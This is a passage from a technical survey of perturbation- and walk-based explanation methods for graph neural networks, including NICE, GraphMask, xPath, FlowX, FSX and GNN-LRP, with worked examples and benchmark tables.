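They measure size by the average squared length of the messages in a layer. If the mask multiplies the message on edge $e$ by $\rho_e$, and that message accounts for a share $\eta_e$ of the total squared length, the fraction that remains is

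$$1 - \sum_e (1-\rho_e^2)\,\eta_e.$$

With messages of 6, 3 and 3, the squares add up to 54. Each 3 contributes 9/54 = 1/6 of that total, and halving one removes three quarters of its share, so 1 − 0.75/6 = 87.5% of the size remains. Luo and colleagues call this effect scale drift and argue that it accumulates with depth. Their proof holds each layer's inputs fixed and adds up the separate effects, so it doesn't establish how the size changes when one layer's masked output feeds into the next. They measured this change in GCN and GIN networks and found that masking shrank the messages from the first layer on, and that the difference persisted or widened in later layers.

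Their alternative replaces part of each message with noise of the same length. For a message $m$, it draws a vector $\epsilon$ that is as long as $m$ but points in a random direction, and sends

$$\sqrt{\rho}\; m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\epsilon.$$

At $\rho = 1$ the message is intact, and at $\rho = 0$ it is pure noise. The random direction averages to zero, so the expected squared length is $\rho\|m\|^2 + (1-\rho)\|m\|^2 = \|m\|^2$, the same as for the original message.

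Replacing messages with this noise keeps the size of each message but not the size of their sum. The messages 6, 3 and 3 add up to 12, whose square is 144. If noise replaces all three, the expected square of their sum is 54. Because the noise averages to zero, the average output under pure noise can differ from the output under message suppression only where the network is nonlinear.

NICE, the full method, learns one value of $\rho$ per edge and uses it in every layer. It searches for values that preserve the predicted class across many noise samples while restoring as few messages as possible. It then scores each edge by how much restoring its messages reduced the damage to the prediction, which it calculates by adding up the gradient as the values rise from zero to their learned levels.

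Luo and colleagues tested NICE on eight molecular tasks in which chemists know the substructure that determines the label. NICE improved recall of the annotated edges by 8.67% on average and AUC, a measure of ranking quality, by 7.57% over the strongest alternative. These gains come from the whole method, including its training objective and edge scoring, so they don't show how much the noise contributed.

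A more direct comparison keeps a chosen set of edges intact and either masks all the others or replaces their messages with noise. The table gives the drop in the log-probability of the predicted class when the intact edges are the annotated ones, and when they are an equal number of random ones:

| Task | Annotated share of edges | Annotated edges kept: masking | Annotated edges kept: noise | Random edges kept: masking | Random edges kept: noise |
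|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rings | 61% | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Size of rings | 46% | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Benzene | 13% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Mutagenicity | 4% | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Fluoride-carbonyl | 3% | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Alkane-carbonyl | 1% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

Luo and colleagues report that noise reduced the drop by an average of 78.8% on the two ring tasks when the annotated edges were kept. On the other four tasks, noise made little difference or led to a larger drop. One possible reason is that about half of the messages stay intact in the ring tasks but almost none do in the others, so the network receives little intact information there under either method.

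A smaller drop is not always desirable. If an explanation contains the right edges, keeping them should preserve the prediction better than keeping random ones. On the ring-size task, masking showed this difference, with a drop of 0.36 for the explanation's edges and 0.48 for random ones, though the spread between molecules was wide. Noise gave smaller drops but no such difference (0.14 against 0.13). The evidence is stronger that noise preserves the network's internal state. The representation of the whole graph stayed closer to the original with noise than with masking in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other.

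### Graphs unlike the training data

Changing the weights or the size of messages can put a network in a state it never encountered in training. The output may then reflect how the network handles unfamiliar inputs rather than what the removed neighbour contributed. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) notes that evaluations of explanations often neglect this problem.

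The problem is severe for knowledge graphs, which store facts as edges between people, places and other entities. *RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) explains networks that predict missing facts in these graphs. Its explanations contain from 25 to 1,000 edges, while the training graphs contain from 87,000 to more than a million.

Kubo and colleagues addressed this by training a second network on graphs with randomly missing edges and using it to evaluate the masked graphs while the explainer learns. On the full graph, this network was about as accurate as the original, and its accuracy fell less as they removed more edges at random. They then trained another version on graphs that were missing distant edges more often than edges near the entity in question, because the relevant facts are usually close by. This version generally did better still on neighbourhoods of different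 sizes.

However, a second network may rely on different edges from the network being explained. Kubo and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the explanations to the original network and checking whether it still predicts correctly. The original network then receives unfamiliar inputs again, but this problem affects every explainer in the comparison.

RAW-Explainer also shows that the choice of intervention is easy to miss in a method's details. It multiplies messages by mask values, which resembles message suppression, but when a network takes a mean, the method also adjusts the denominator to the number of neighbours with significant mask values. Masking one of the 3s completely would then give 4.5, as structural deletion does.

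### Masked atoms that still inform the model

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) describes SubgraphX, a method that searches for important subgraphs. SubgraphX masks nodes by setting their features to zero, sparing only the target node when the prediction concerns a single node. A masked node keeps its edges, so the network can still use its connections.

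Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues, in *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking*, measured how much information leaks through in this way by using pairs of larger molecules that share a fragment. For each fragment, they chose the pair whose predicted solubility differed most and masked everything the two molecules did not share. If masking hid those atoms completely, the network would give both molecules the same prediction.

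With one attachment point between the shared and the masked part, the average difference was 2.81 before masking and still 2.08 after setting the masked atoms' features to zero. The network was a three-layer GIN with a readout that averages over all atoms, so masked atoms could still affect the result by relaying messages and by counting towards the average. This means the result could depend even on the size of the masked part.

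Janisiów and colleagues propose replacing the masked part with other chemically plausible fragments and averaging the predictions for the resulting molecules. They generated the fragments with CReM, which takes fragments seen in a similar context in a database of real compounds, and with DiffLinker, which builds new ones atom by atom. The difference fell to 1.68 with CReM and 1.81 with DiffLinker, which is still large. CReM produced valid molecules for only 454 of the 517 pairs, and DiffLinker for only 347. The other pairs may have been harder, which would tilt the comparison somewhat in favour of the new method.

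The molecules with replaced fragments were closer to the test data in the network's internal representation than those with zeroed atoms. But replacement measures something different from zeroing, because it compares a fragment with the alternatives that a generator happens to suggest, and these have effects of their own.

The masking method can change which explainer scores best. Janisiów and colleagues masked the atoms that an explainer had identified as raising or lowering a prediction, and counted how often the prediction moved in the expected direction, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. On CYP3A4, a dataset about inhibition of a liver enzyme, Integrated Gradients scored 84% and the gradient-based method Grad-CAM scored 79% when the atoms' features were set to zero. When CReM replaced the atoms with other fragments, Integrated Gradients fell to 56% and Grad-CAM to 72%. Janisiów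 and colleagues suggest that leaked information may inflate the scores for zeroed features. Random variation in the replacement fragments could also lower the CReM scores, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Removing all of an atom's edges can also leave information behind, because the atom stays in the graph and a readout still includes its features. *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (2024) found that these isolated nodes helped networks retrained on the reduced graphs when the nodes had features, and made no significant difference when they had none. The paper therefore proposes deleting them too. This problem affects only predictions about whole graphs, because an isolated node can't pass information to the target node in a prediction about a single node.

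## Perturbing edges, layers and routes instead of nodes

Deleting a node cuts every route through it, and masking its features removes the signal on every route that begins there. Separating those routes requires smaller cuts. From coarse to fine, the options are to remove an edge from every layer, to remove it from one layer only, or to block all the walks that follow a single path. The finer cuts take more work and can still fail to separate some routes.

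### Cutting an edge in one layer

Input-edge occlusion removes an edge from the graph, and so from every layer, and records the change in output. He and colleagues compare this method with layerwise occlusion, which removes an edge from only one layer.

The two-layer square shows the difference. The source s reaches the target t through a and b, every weight is 1/3, and the output is 18. If the other weights stay fixed, as under message suppression, four possible cuts have these effects:

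| Cut | Walks removed | Drop in output |
|---|---|---|
| Edge from a to t, both layers | s–a–t, a–a–t, t–a–t, a–t–t | 7 |
| Edge from a to t, second layer | s–a–t, a–a–t, t–a–t | 6 |
| Edge from a to t, first layer | a–t–t | 1 |
| Edge from s to a, first layer | s–a–t | 3 |

Removing the edge from a to t in both layers lowers the output as much as deleting a, because every signal that starts at a or passes through it must use that edge to reach t. The score of 7 therefore combines signals from three sources. Only the cut between s and a isolates the route from s through a.

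In a two-layer network, cutting first-layer edges is enough to separate all the routes to a given target, because each edge determines the source and the relay, so only one walk uses it. Layerwise occlusion can therefore distinguish the two models in which p and q send their signals through opposite relays. With three layers, no single edge in any layer determines the source and both intermediate nodes of a walk.

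For a linear network, He and colleagues give a formula for the score of the edge from $i$ to $j$ in a single layer. In a shorter notation it reads:

$$C_{ij} = D_j \, g_{ij} \, h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the state of node $i$ before that layer, $g_{ij}$ is the sensitivity of the new state of $j$ to $h_i$, and $D_j$ is the sensitivity of the output to the new state of $j$. The state $h_i$ combines everything that has reached $i$ so far, so the score merges all the sources behind $i$. The factor $D_j$ covers every continuation from $j$ to the target, so the score merges those too.

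The scores within each layer add up to the whole output. In the square, the three second-layer edges into t have scores of 6, 7 and 5, which add up to 18, and the scores of the nine first-layer edges also add up to 18. Adding scores across both layers would count the output twice.

The formula also saves time, because one backward pass through a linear network gives the score of every layer edge without removing any. With nonlinear steps the equality is no longer exact, but He and colleagues found that gradients and layerwise occlusion gave very similar scores in every layer of a four-layer ReLU network trained on the infection task.

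### Learning which messages a network can do without

Removing layer edges one at a time has the same weakness as removing nodes one at a time. If two messages are redundant, each scores zero. Testing every combination of layer edges would avoid this, but there are far too many. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, instead train a small network to predict which messages the original network can do without. Their method, GraphMask, replaces the message $m$ on each layer edge by

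$$\tilde m = z\,m + (1-z)\,b$$

where the gate $z$ is 1 to keep the message and 0 to replace it, and $b$ is a baseline vector that the method learns for each layer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues replace messages instead of removing them because a network trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when a node has only a few. An edge may then matter for the normalisation even if the content of its message does not.

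GraphMask computes each gate from the message and the states of the nodes at both ends. Training minimizes the number of messages the gates keep while holding the output within a set tolerance of the original. The same gate network is trained on many graphs and then used to explain new ones.

This design is meant to prevent what Schlichtkrull and colleagues call hindsight bias. A method that optimises a separate mask for each prediction can find a small set of edges that happens to produce the right answer, even if the network used many more. GraphMask's gates receive only the information the network had when it computed the message, which does not include the final prediction.

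They tested this on star-shaped graphs with 6 to 12 outer nodes and coloured edges. A one-layer network has to decide whether there are more edges of colour x than of colour y, so it must count both colours. But if the answer is yes, keeping a single edge of colour x gives the same answer, and if the answer is no, removing every edge does. The table shows how well each method recovered the edges that the network has to count, in percent:

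| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, optimised for each prediction | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Erasure search looks for the largest set of edges whose removal preserves the prediction. Training the gates across many graphs raised recall from 26.2% to 100%, which is strong evidence that hindsight bias had caused the low recall. However, the test used a one-layer network, which has no relays, so it does not show whether GraphMask finds routes.

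GraphMask reveals more about layers when applied to larger networks. One such network answers questions by combining evidence from several documents. Its nodes are mentions of people, places and other entities, and it has three message-passing layers. GraphMask kept 27% of the layer edges, and accuracy changed by only 0.4%. Nearly three quarters of the edges in these graphs connect mentions that have no other relation to each other. GraphMask kept many of these edges in the first layer but none in the later two, a difference that an explanation with one value per input edge could not have shown.

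GNNExplainer placed only 4.3% of its attribution in the first layer of this network, and the version of GraphMask optimised for each prediction kept almost nothing there. But removing the first layer lowered accuracy by 26%, more than removing either other layer. This supports GraphMask's account of where the network gathers its information.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues also examined a network that labels the roles of words in a sentence and has built-in gates on its messages. The gate values were a poor guide to importance. Dropping the messages with unusually low values removed 42% of the edges and lowered F1 by 16.1%. GraphMask dropped at least 84% of the messages in two versions of the network, and the loss was less than 1%.

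These results contrast with the benchmark by Nerini and colleagues, in which GraphMask's edge rankings did no better than random ones. The two evaluations measure different things. GraphMask decides whether to keep or drop each message, and its gates end up close to 0 or 1, so they contain little information about how the messages it keeps rank in importance. It is unclear whether this explains the low score.

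Schlichtkrull and colleagues find routes by chaining together the edges that GraphMask keeps at each layer. In the question-answering network, 52% of the paths they found began with an edge between otherwise unrelated mentions and continued over two edges that link mentions by matching text or a shared document. But a chain of kept edges shows only that information could have travelled the whole route, because the message on the second edge may matter for information that didn't arrive over the first.

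### A junction with two ways out

*FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this problem with a traffic jam. Roads from v₁ and v₅ lead into a crossing, v₂, and roads lead out of it to v₃ and v₄. An explanation based on edges marks all four roads as causes of the jam. A planner who wants to build an overpass also needs to know whether the traffic from v₁ continues to v₃ or to v₄.

Scores for individual layer edges can also fail to resolve this. Suppose one unit of cars arrives from v₁ and one unit of bikes from v₅. In network A, cars continue to v₃ and bikes to v₄. In network B, cars continue to v₄ and bikes to v₃. Both networks have two layers, and their output is the total traffic that reaches v₃ and v₄, which is 2. Each road carries traffic in only one layer, and removing any one of the four roads lowers the output by 1 in both networks.

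The ambiguity arises because v₂ can hold two numbers, one for cars and one for bikes. If every node had just one number, v₂ would add the two arrivals and could not send them to different exits.

Removing two layer edges at once distinguishes the networks:

| Roads removed | Output of network A | Output of network B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| v₁ to v₂ | 1 | 1 |
| v₂ to v₃ | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

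The interaction formula gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 for network A and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for network B. In each case, the result is the amount of traffic from v₁ that continues to v₃. This is the same calculation as masking a source and deleting a relay together, and it has the same drawback, which is that the number of runs doubles with every additional layer.

### Blocking one path with xPath

xPath, the method that Li and colleagues designed for networks with several types of nodes and edges, blocks a whole path in a single run. It changes the input graph and needs no access to the model's parameters. Each explanation consists of a source node and a path from it to the target.

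Li and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a graph with a target A and the path D–C–B–A. They mention six one-way edges: D to C, C to B, B to C, B to A, C to A, and E to B. D can also reach A along the shorter path D–C–A. Masking D, deleting C or removing the edge from D to C disturbs both paths. Removing the edge from B to A blocks only the longer path for D, but it also blocks E–B–A.

To block just one path, xPath first needs a rule for which walks belong to it. A walk belongs to a path if its final stretch meets these conditions:

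- It starts at the path's source and reaches the target only at its end.
- Each step either stays at the same node or follows an edge of the path, in either direction.
- Erasing all the loops leaves exactly the path.

So D–C–B–C–B–A belongs to the path D–C–B–A, but D–C–A does not. Taken literally, the rule excludes a signal that reaches A early and stays there through a self-loop, although the procedure below would block that signal too.

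The rule covers only the final stretch, so the signal may have started further back. If the graph had an edge from another node F to D, then in a four-layer network the rule would also count F–D–C–B–A under the path D–C–B–A. The score for D along this path would then include signals that D only relays. This can't happen if the path has as many edges as the network has layers, because no layer is left to carry a signal to D from another node.

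### Rewiring the graph

The rewiring works as follows for the path D–C–B–A:

1. Create a copy of each relay on the path, with the same features and type as the original. The copies here are C′ and B′.
2. Connect the copies in the same way as the path connects the originals, with edges from D to C′, from C′ to B′ and from B′ back to C′. Do not connect B′ to A.
3. Give each copy the outgoing edges of its original that lead away from the path. Here this adds an edge from C′ to A.
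4. Remove the edge from D to C.

The signal from D can now enter only C′. From there it can go straight to A, which replaces D–C–A, or move to B′. B′ has no edge to A and can only send the signal back to C′, so the path D–C–B–A is blocked. The walk E–B–A still runs through the original nodes.

Li and colleagues prove that the rewired graph blocks every walk that belongs to the path and keeps an equivalent of every other walk to the target, meaning a walk through nodes and edges with the same features and types. The theorem does not rule out duplicated walks or changed walk weights, and both occur in the example.

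Take a three-layer network that sums its messages, has no self-loops and gives every node the feature 1. Four walks end at A, so the output is 4:

| Walk | Copies before rewiring | Copies after rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| D–C–B–A | 1 | 0 |
| B–C–B–A | 1 | 1 |
| E–B–C–A | 1 | 1 |
| C–B–C–A | 1 | 2 |
| Output | 4 | 4 |

The walk C–B–C–A now has a duplicate, C′–B′–C′–A, because the copies have their own features and send them out. The duplicate adds exactly as much as the blocked walk contributed, so the output doesn't change and the path appears to have no influence.

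The rewiring also changes weights that depend on the number of neighbours. A now receives messages from three nodes instead of two, and C from one instead of two. If the network takes a mean, the weight of the unrelated walk E–B–C–A rises from 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 to 1/2 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/6. The change in the prediction then combines the loss of the path with a reweighting of other routes, as it does under structural deletion. The networks in Li and colleagues' experiments use attention, where a copied neighbour also takes weight from the others, and the experiments don't separate these effects.

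### Scoring and searching for paths

xPath's influence score is +1 or −1, depending on whether blocking the path changes the label, plus the drop in the original label's probability. Any path that changes the label therefore ranks above any path that doesn't. Blocking one path might lower the probability from 0.51 to 0.49 and change the label, for a score of 1.02. Blocking another might lower it from 0.99 to 0.55 without changing the label, for a score of only −0.56, although its effect on the probability is far larger.

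A graph usually has too many paths to test them all, so xPath builds them backwards from the target. In each round, it extends every new candidate by one edge in up to $m$ randomly chosen ways, scores the results, and keeps the $b$ best paths found so far. With $b = 2$ and $m = 10$, the settings Li and colleagues used in most experiments, explaining one prediction of a three-layer network requires at most 60 rewired graphs.

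This search works best if the last part of an important path also has a high score. This is somewhat plausible, because every walk that belongs to D–C–B–A also belongs to C–B–A. But if a relay passes on a contribution of 3 from one source and −3 from another, blocking the edge from that relay to the target changes nothing. The search may discard the edge before it tests either of the longer paths that end with it.

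### How faithful were the paths?

Li and colleagues tested xPath on networks that classify papers in the ACM graph, authors in DBLP or films in IMDB. The networks were two- and three-layer versions of SimpleHGN and a two-layer Heterogeneous Graph Transformer (HGT). Each explanation contained about five nodes.

Their main measure, accuracy fidelity, is the share of correctly classified targets whose label changes when the network receives only the explanation, so lower is better. The table gives some results in percent. The attention column comes from a simple baseline that multiplies the attention weights along each path to the target and adds up the products for each source.

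| Graph | Network | Attention | PGM-Explainer | SubgraphX | xPath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | SimpleHGN, 3 layers | 6.5 | 31.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| ACM | HGT | 0.2 | 46.7 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| DBLP | SimpleHGN, 3 layers | 4.9 | 31.9 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| DBLP | HGT | 2.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| IMDB | SimpleHGN, 3 layers | 10.1 | 9.4 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| IMDB | HGT | 0.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 |

xPath had the lowest value in eight of the nine combinations of graph and network, and its lead over every other method was statistically significant in four. It was also much faster. Explaining the test nodes of DBLP with the three-layer network took 1.2 hours, compared with 27.9 for SubgraphX and 46.0 for PGM-Explainer. On a second measure, the drop in the probability of the original label, SubgraphX did better with two of the three networks on DBLP. Li and colleagues attribute this to the influence score, which gives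 priority to changes of label.

The exception in the table is ACM with HGT, where xPath scored 5.5 and the attention baseline 0.2. Li and colleagues examined the failures and found that the explanations contained no author nodes. Subject nodes have many more connections than author nodes, so paths from one paper to another through a shared subject filled all the available places. Replacing the lowest-ranked path in each explanation with the best path involving an author lowered xPath's score to 0.0. This supports their diagnosis, but they devised the remedy after examining the same test cases, so the result doesn't show how xPath would perform on new ones.

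Li and colleagues add that both measures are unfair to xPath, because they merge the selected paths into one subgraph, while xPath scores each path separately. Merging also limits what the good results show, because the network can combine the subgraph's nodes and edges into paths that xPath did not select. A low value means that these nodes and edges are enough to preserve the prediction, but the network may have used other paths among them.

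In another test, Li and colleagues built explanations from the paths with the lowest influence scores, and these were consistently worse at preserving the predictions. The scores therefore contain information about which parts of the graph matter, even if the rewiring distorts some scores.

### Sharing credit among walks with FlowX

FlowX, for which Gui and colleagues devised their traffic example, scores every walk. It treats the walks as players in a cooperative game and approximates their Shapley values. This requires the output with some walks present and others absent, but there is no direct way to remove a single walk, because every message mixes the signals of all the walks that share its layer edge. For instance, removing the edge from v₁ to v₂ in the first layer stops every walk that begins with that step.

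FlowX therefore removes layer edges one at a time, in random order, until none are left. After each removal, it divides the change in output equally among the walks that the removal eliminated. It repeats this with new random orders, usually 50 in total. A molecule with 60 one-way edges has 180 layer edges in a three-layer network, so 50 orders require 9,000 removals, though many of them can run in parallel.

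The equal division gives some credit to walks that contributed nothing. In network A, the cars from v₁ continue to v₃, and nothing travels from v₁ to v₄. But if FlowX removes the road from v₁ to v₂ first, both walks disappear together and get half a unit each. If it removes the road from v₂ to v₄ beforehand, the unused walk is already gone, and the walk to v₃ gets more of the credit. Counting only the four layer edges that carry traffic, the average scores depend on when a walk disappears:

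| Step at which the walk disappears | Score of a walk in use | Score of an unused walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over all orders | 2/3 | 1/3 |

If one could remove the walks individually, their Shapley values would be 1 and 0. FlowX still ranks the walks correctly here, and it distinguishes network A from network B, which scores for single layer edges can't do. It can do both because it removes edges in combination. But a positive score for a walk does not prove that a signal travelled along it.

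### Training the walk scores

Gui and colleagues use these averages as a starting point for a learning stage. FlowX keeps a separate average for each step of the removal process and learns how much to weight each step, using the same weights for all walks in a graph. In the traffic example, giving more weight to later steps would bring the scores closer to 1 and 0.

During training, however, the method adds up the scores of all the walks that use a layer edge, turns these totals into a mask over layer edges, and checks how the mask affects the prediction. One version is trained to find layer edges whose removal changes the prediction, and another to find layer edges that are enough to preserve it. A penalty keeps the share of selected edges close to a chosen value.

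In the traffic example, each road's total is the same in both networks. Before training it is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. The training objective therefore doesn't depend on whether the walk scores describe the routes of network A or those of network B. Any information that distinguishes the two networks has to come from the sampling stage.

Gui and colleagues compared FlowX with ten other methods on nine datasets, using GIN networks. When they removed the highest-scoring edges, the version of FlowX trained to find necessary edges changed the predictions more than any other method, at every explanation size they tested. When they kept only the highest-scoring edges, the version trained to preserve the prediction did better than most methods on nearly all the datasets.

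The exception was Graph-SST2, a set of sentences labelled as positive or negative, where RC-Explainer preserved the predictions better. RC-Explainer starts with an empty subgraph and adds to it, so it searches very small subgraphs thoroughly. Gui and colleagues suggest that this suits sentences in which one or two words are enough to reveal the sentiment.

For these comparisons, Gui and colleagues converted every explanation into edge scores. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results measure how well FlowX selects edges, not whether it identifies the right walks. They test walks more directly in a separate experiment with planted routes.

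To isolate the benefit of scoring walks, Gui and colleagues also tested a variant called FlowMask, which learns one score per walk but uses the same training objective as GNNExplainer. FlowMask did clearly better than GNNExplainer on seven of the nine datasets when the test removed edges, and on six when it kept them. They attribute this to the finer unit of explanation. But FlowMask's walk scores also give each edge a separate mask value in every layer, while GNNExplainer gives each edge one value for the whole network. That difference alone could explain the advantage. A version of GNNExplainer with a separate mask for each layer would be a better comparison.

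### FSX and the return to node scores

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FSX*, try to reduce the cost of methods like FlowX. The paper's abstract describes a procedure that perturbs nodes during a single forward pass and measures how the message flows change. The algorithm itself is simpler. It multiplies the message from $u$ to $v$ in layer $\ell$ by a factor $\gamma$ below 1, completes the run, and records

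$$S(u,v,\ell) = \big|\, s - s_{(u,v,\ell)} \,\big|$$

where $s$ is the original output for the class in question and $s_{(u,v,\ell)}$ is the output with the weakened message. It therefore measures changes in the output, not in the messages, and it needs an additional run for every layer edge.

Feng and colleagues use the term "message flow" for a single layer edge, whereas Gui and colleagues use it for a whole walk. With $\gamma = 0$, the FSX score is the absolute value of the layerwise occlusion score. FSX's scores therefore can't separate the routes in the traffic example, where all four roads would get the same value in both networks. They also don't show whether a message supports or opposes the prediction.

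FSX then selects the top 20% of layer edges and merges them into a subgraph of the input graph. If an edge appears in several layers, FSX adds its scores, so the explanation no longer shows in which layer the edge mattered. Finally, a cooperative game between the nodes of this subgraph gives each node a single score. The value of a group of nodes in this game is the network's output for those nodes alone, multiplied by a factor that grows with the scores of the edges among them.

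The two models with opposite relays show how much this loses. With $\gamma = 0$, the edge from p to a scores 3 in model 1 and 1 in model 2, so the first stage distinguishes the models. But each node's exact final score is the same in both, because model 2 is model 1 with a and b exchanged, and the two relays have equivalent roles within each model.

Feng and colleagues tested FSX on two sets of molecules and two sets of short texts, using three-layer GIN networks. They report that removing the nodes FSX selected changed the predictions more than removing those chosen by FlowX, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer or GraphEXT, another method based on Shapley values, and that it took substantially less time. The test removes or keeps whole nodes, so it supports using layer-edge scores to narrow down quickly which nodes matter, but it doesn't test whether the layer edges form the routes the network used.

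## Splitting a prediction into walks

FlowX removes layer edges many times because no single removal eliminates just one walk. An analyst with access to the network's weights can instead calculate each walk's contribution. That contribution is unique in a linear network, but it depends on a convention when the network has ReLU units and constant terms.

### The contribution of one walk

In a linear network, a walk contributes its source's feature multiplied by the weights along the walk. In the two-layer square, s–a–t therefore contributes 27 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 3 of the 18 units of output.

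Switching the walk's layer edges on and off gives the same number. Let $\omega_1$ be 1 if the edge from s to a is on in the first layer and 0 if it is off, and let $\omega_2$ do the same for the edge from a to t in the second layer. All other weights stay fixed, as under message suppression. The output is then

$$f(\omega_1,\omega_2) = P\,\omega_1\omega_2 + Q\,\omega_2 + R$$

where $P$ is the contribution of s–a–t, $Q$ that of the other walks over the second edge (a–a–t and t–a–t), and $R$ that of all remaining walks. Here $P=3$, $Q=3$ and $R=12$. The mixed difference isolates $P$:

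$$f(1,1) - f(0,1) - f(1,0) + f(0,0) = 18 - 15 - 12 + 12 = 3.$$

For a walk $w$ through $L$ layers, the general formula is

$$c_w\,x_u = \sum_{T \subseteq w} (-1)^{L-|T|} f(T)$$

where $u$ is the source, $c_w$ is the product of the weights, and $f(T)$ is the output when only the layer edges in $T$ are on among those of $w$. Edges outside $w$ are always on. Any other walk lacks at least one edge of $w$, and flipping that edge's switch doesn't affect it, so its terms cancel in pairs. Only $w$ itself is left. The formula follows directly from the sum over walks that He and Mishne use in their analysis of edge gradients.

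Taken literally, this requires $2^L$ runs per walk. Switching every second edge is enough, because the edges on either side of a step already fix the nodes it connects. A ten-layer network then needs 32 runs per walk instead of 1,024. But there may be thousands of walks, and derivatives give the same numbers with less computation.

### From switches to derivatives

The function $f(\omega_1,\omega_2)$ contains the product $\omega_1\omega_2$ only once, so differentiating with respect to both switches also gives $P$. Schnake and colleagues build on this idea. They expand the output as a polynomial in the graph's edge weights. If $\lambda_e$ is the weight of edge $e$, the contribution of a bag $B$ of $L$ edges is

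$$R_B = \frac{1}{\alpha_B!}\,\frac{\partial^L f}{\partial\lambda_{e_1}\cdots\partial\lambda_{e_L}}\;\lambda_{e_1}\cdots\lambda_{e_L}.$$

The factor $\alpha_B!$ corrects for edges that occur more than once. For example, the walk t–t–t uses the self-loop of t twice and contributes $18\lambda^2 = 2$. The second derivative of $18\lambda^2$ is 36, so the walk would count double without division by $2!$.

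The expansion also works for ReLU networks without constant terms. Halving every edge weight in such an $L$-layer network divides the output by $2^L$ and doesn't switch any ReLU unit on or off. When all edge weights are scaled together in this way, the network is therefore a polynomial in which every term has exactly $L$ edge factors. Schnake and colleagues expand around a scaled-down copy of the graph and let the scale approach zero. All terms of other orders vanish, and the contributions of the bags add up to the output.

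Computing $L$-th derivatives directly is impractical for large networks. Schnake and colleagues show that one can work through a walk one edge at a time, if each layer has its own copy of the edge weights. Their first method, GNN-GI, starts at the output and repeatedly multiplies a derivative by an edge weight. For s–a–t the two steps are

$$R_{at} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \lambda_{at}}\,\lambda_{at} = 6, \qquad R_{sat} = \frac{\partial R_{at}}{\partial \lambda_{sa}}\,\lambda_{sa} = 3.$$

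The first step gives everything that arrives at t from a in the second layer, and the second step gives the part of it that came from s. Adding up the walks with the same bag of edges recovers $R_B$.

### Passing relevance backwards

GNN-LRP, the main method of Schnake and colleagues, replaces each derivative step with a rule from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides the output among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and so on down to the input.

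A node's state usually consists of several numbers, and one unit (a neuron) computes each of them. Let $K$ be a node on the walk and $J$ the node before it. For a GCN layer, neuron $j$ of node $J$ receives

$$R_j = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,\hat w_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j' \in J'} \lambda_{J'K}\,h_{j'}\,\hat w_{j'k}}\;R_k, \qquad \hat w = w + \gamma\max(0,w)$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance that neuron $k$ has received from the later part of the walk, $h_j$ is the value of neuron $j$, and $w_{jk}$ is the learned weight between the two neurons. The fraction is the share of $k$'s input that came from $j$, and the denominator runs over all the nodes that send messages to $K$. The setting $\gamma \ge 0$ gives extra weight to positive connections.

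In the square, the calculation for s–a–t goes as follows:

1. The target t starts with a relevance of 18.
2. In the second layer, t received 6 from a, 7 from b and 5 from itself. Node a gets 6/18 of the relevance, which is 6.
3. In the first layer, a received 9 from s, 3 from itself and 6 from t. Node s gets 9/18 of a's relevance, which is 3.

At each node, GNN-LRP keeps only the relevance that came along the chosen walk, whereas ordinary LRP adds up all the relevance arriving from the layer above before passing it on. All weights in this example are positive, so $\gamma$ cancels and the result equals the mixed difference.

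### What ReLU units and constants change

Suppose a ReLU unit computes $\max(0, p-q)$ with $p=3$ and $q=2$, so its output is 1. The methods divide this output in different ways:

| Method | Score of p | Score of q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-GI, or GNN-LRP with γ = 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| GNN-LRP with γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| GNN-LRP with γ = 3 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | −2 | −1 |

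Each of the first four rows adds up to the output, so this requirement isn't enough to determine which of them is right. GNN-GI treats the active unit as if it were linear. A larger $\gamma$ reduces the scores of opposing inputs. The Shapley value also takes into account that the unit would be off if only $q$ were present.

If $p$ were 2 and $q$ were 3, the unit would be inactive, and both GNN-GI and GNN-LRP would give every walk through it a score of zero. Yet removing $q$ would raise the unit's output from 0 to 2. He and Mishne point out that gradients vanish at inactive units and don't show what an edge would do if the unit were active. Walk scores therefore describe the signals that passed, and can miss a neighbour that blocked another neighbour's signal.

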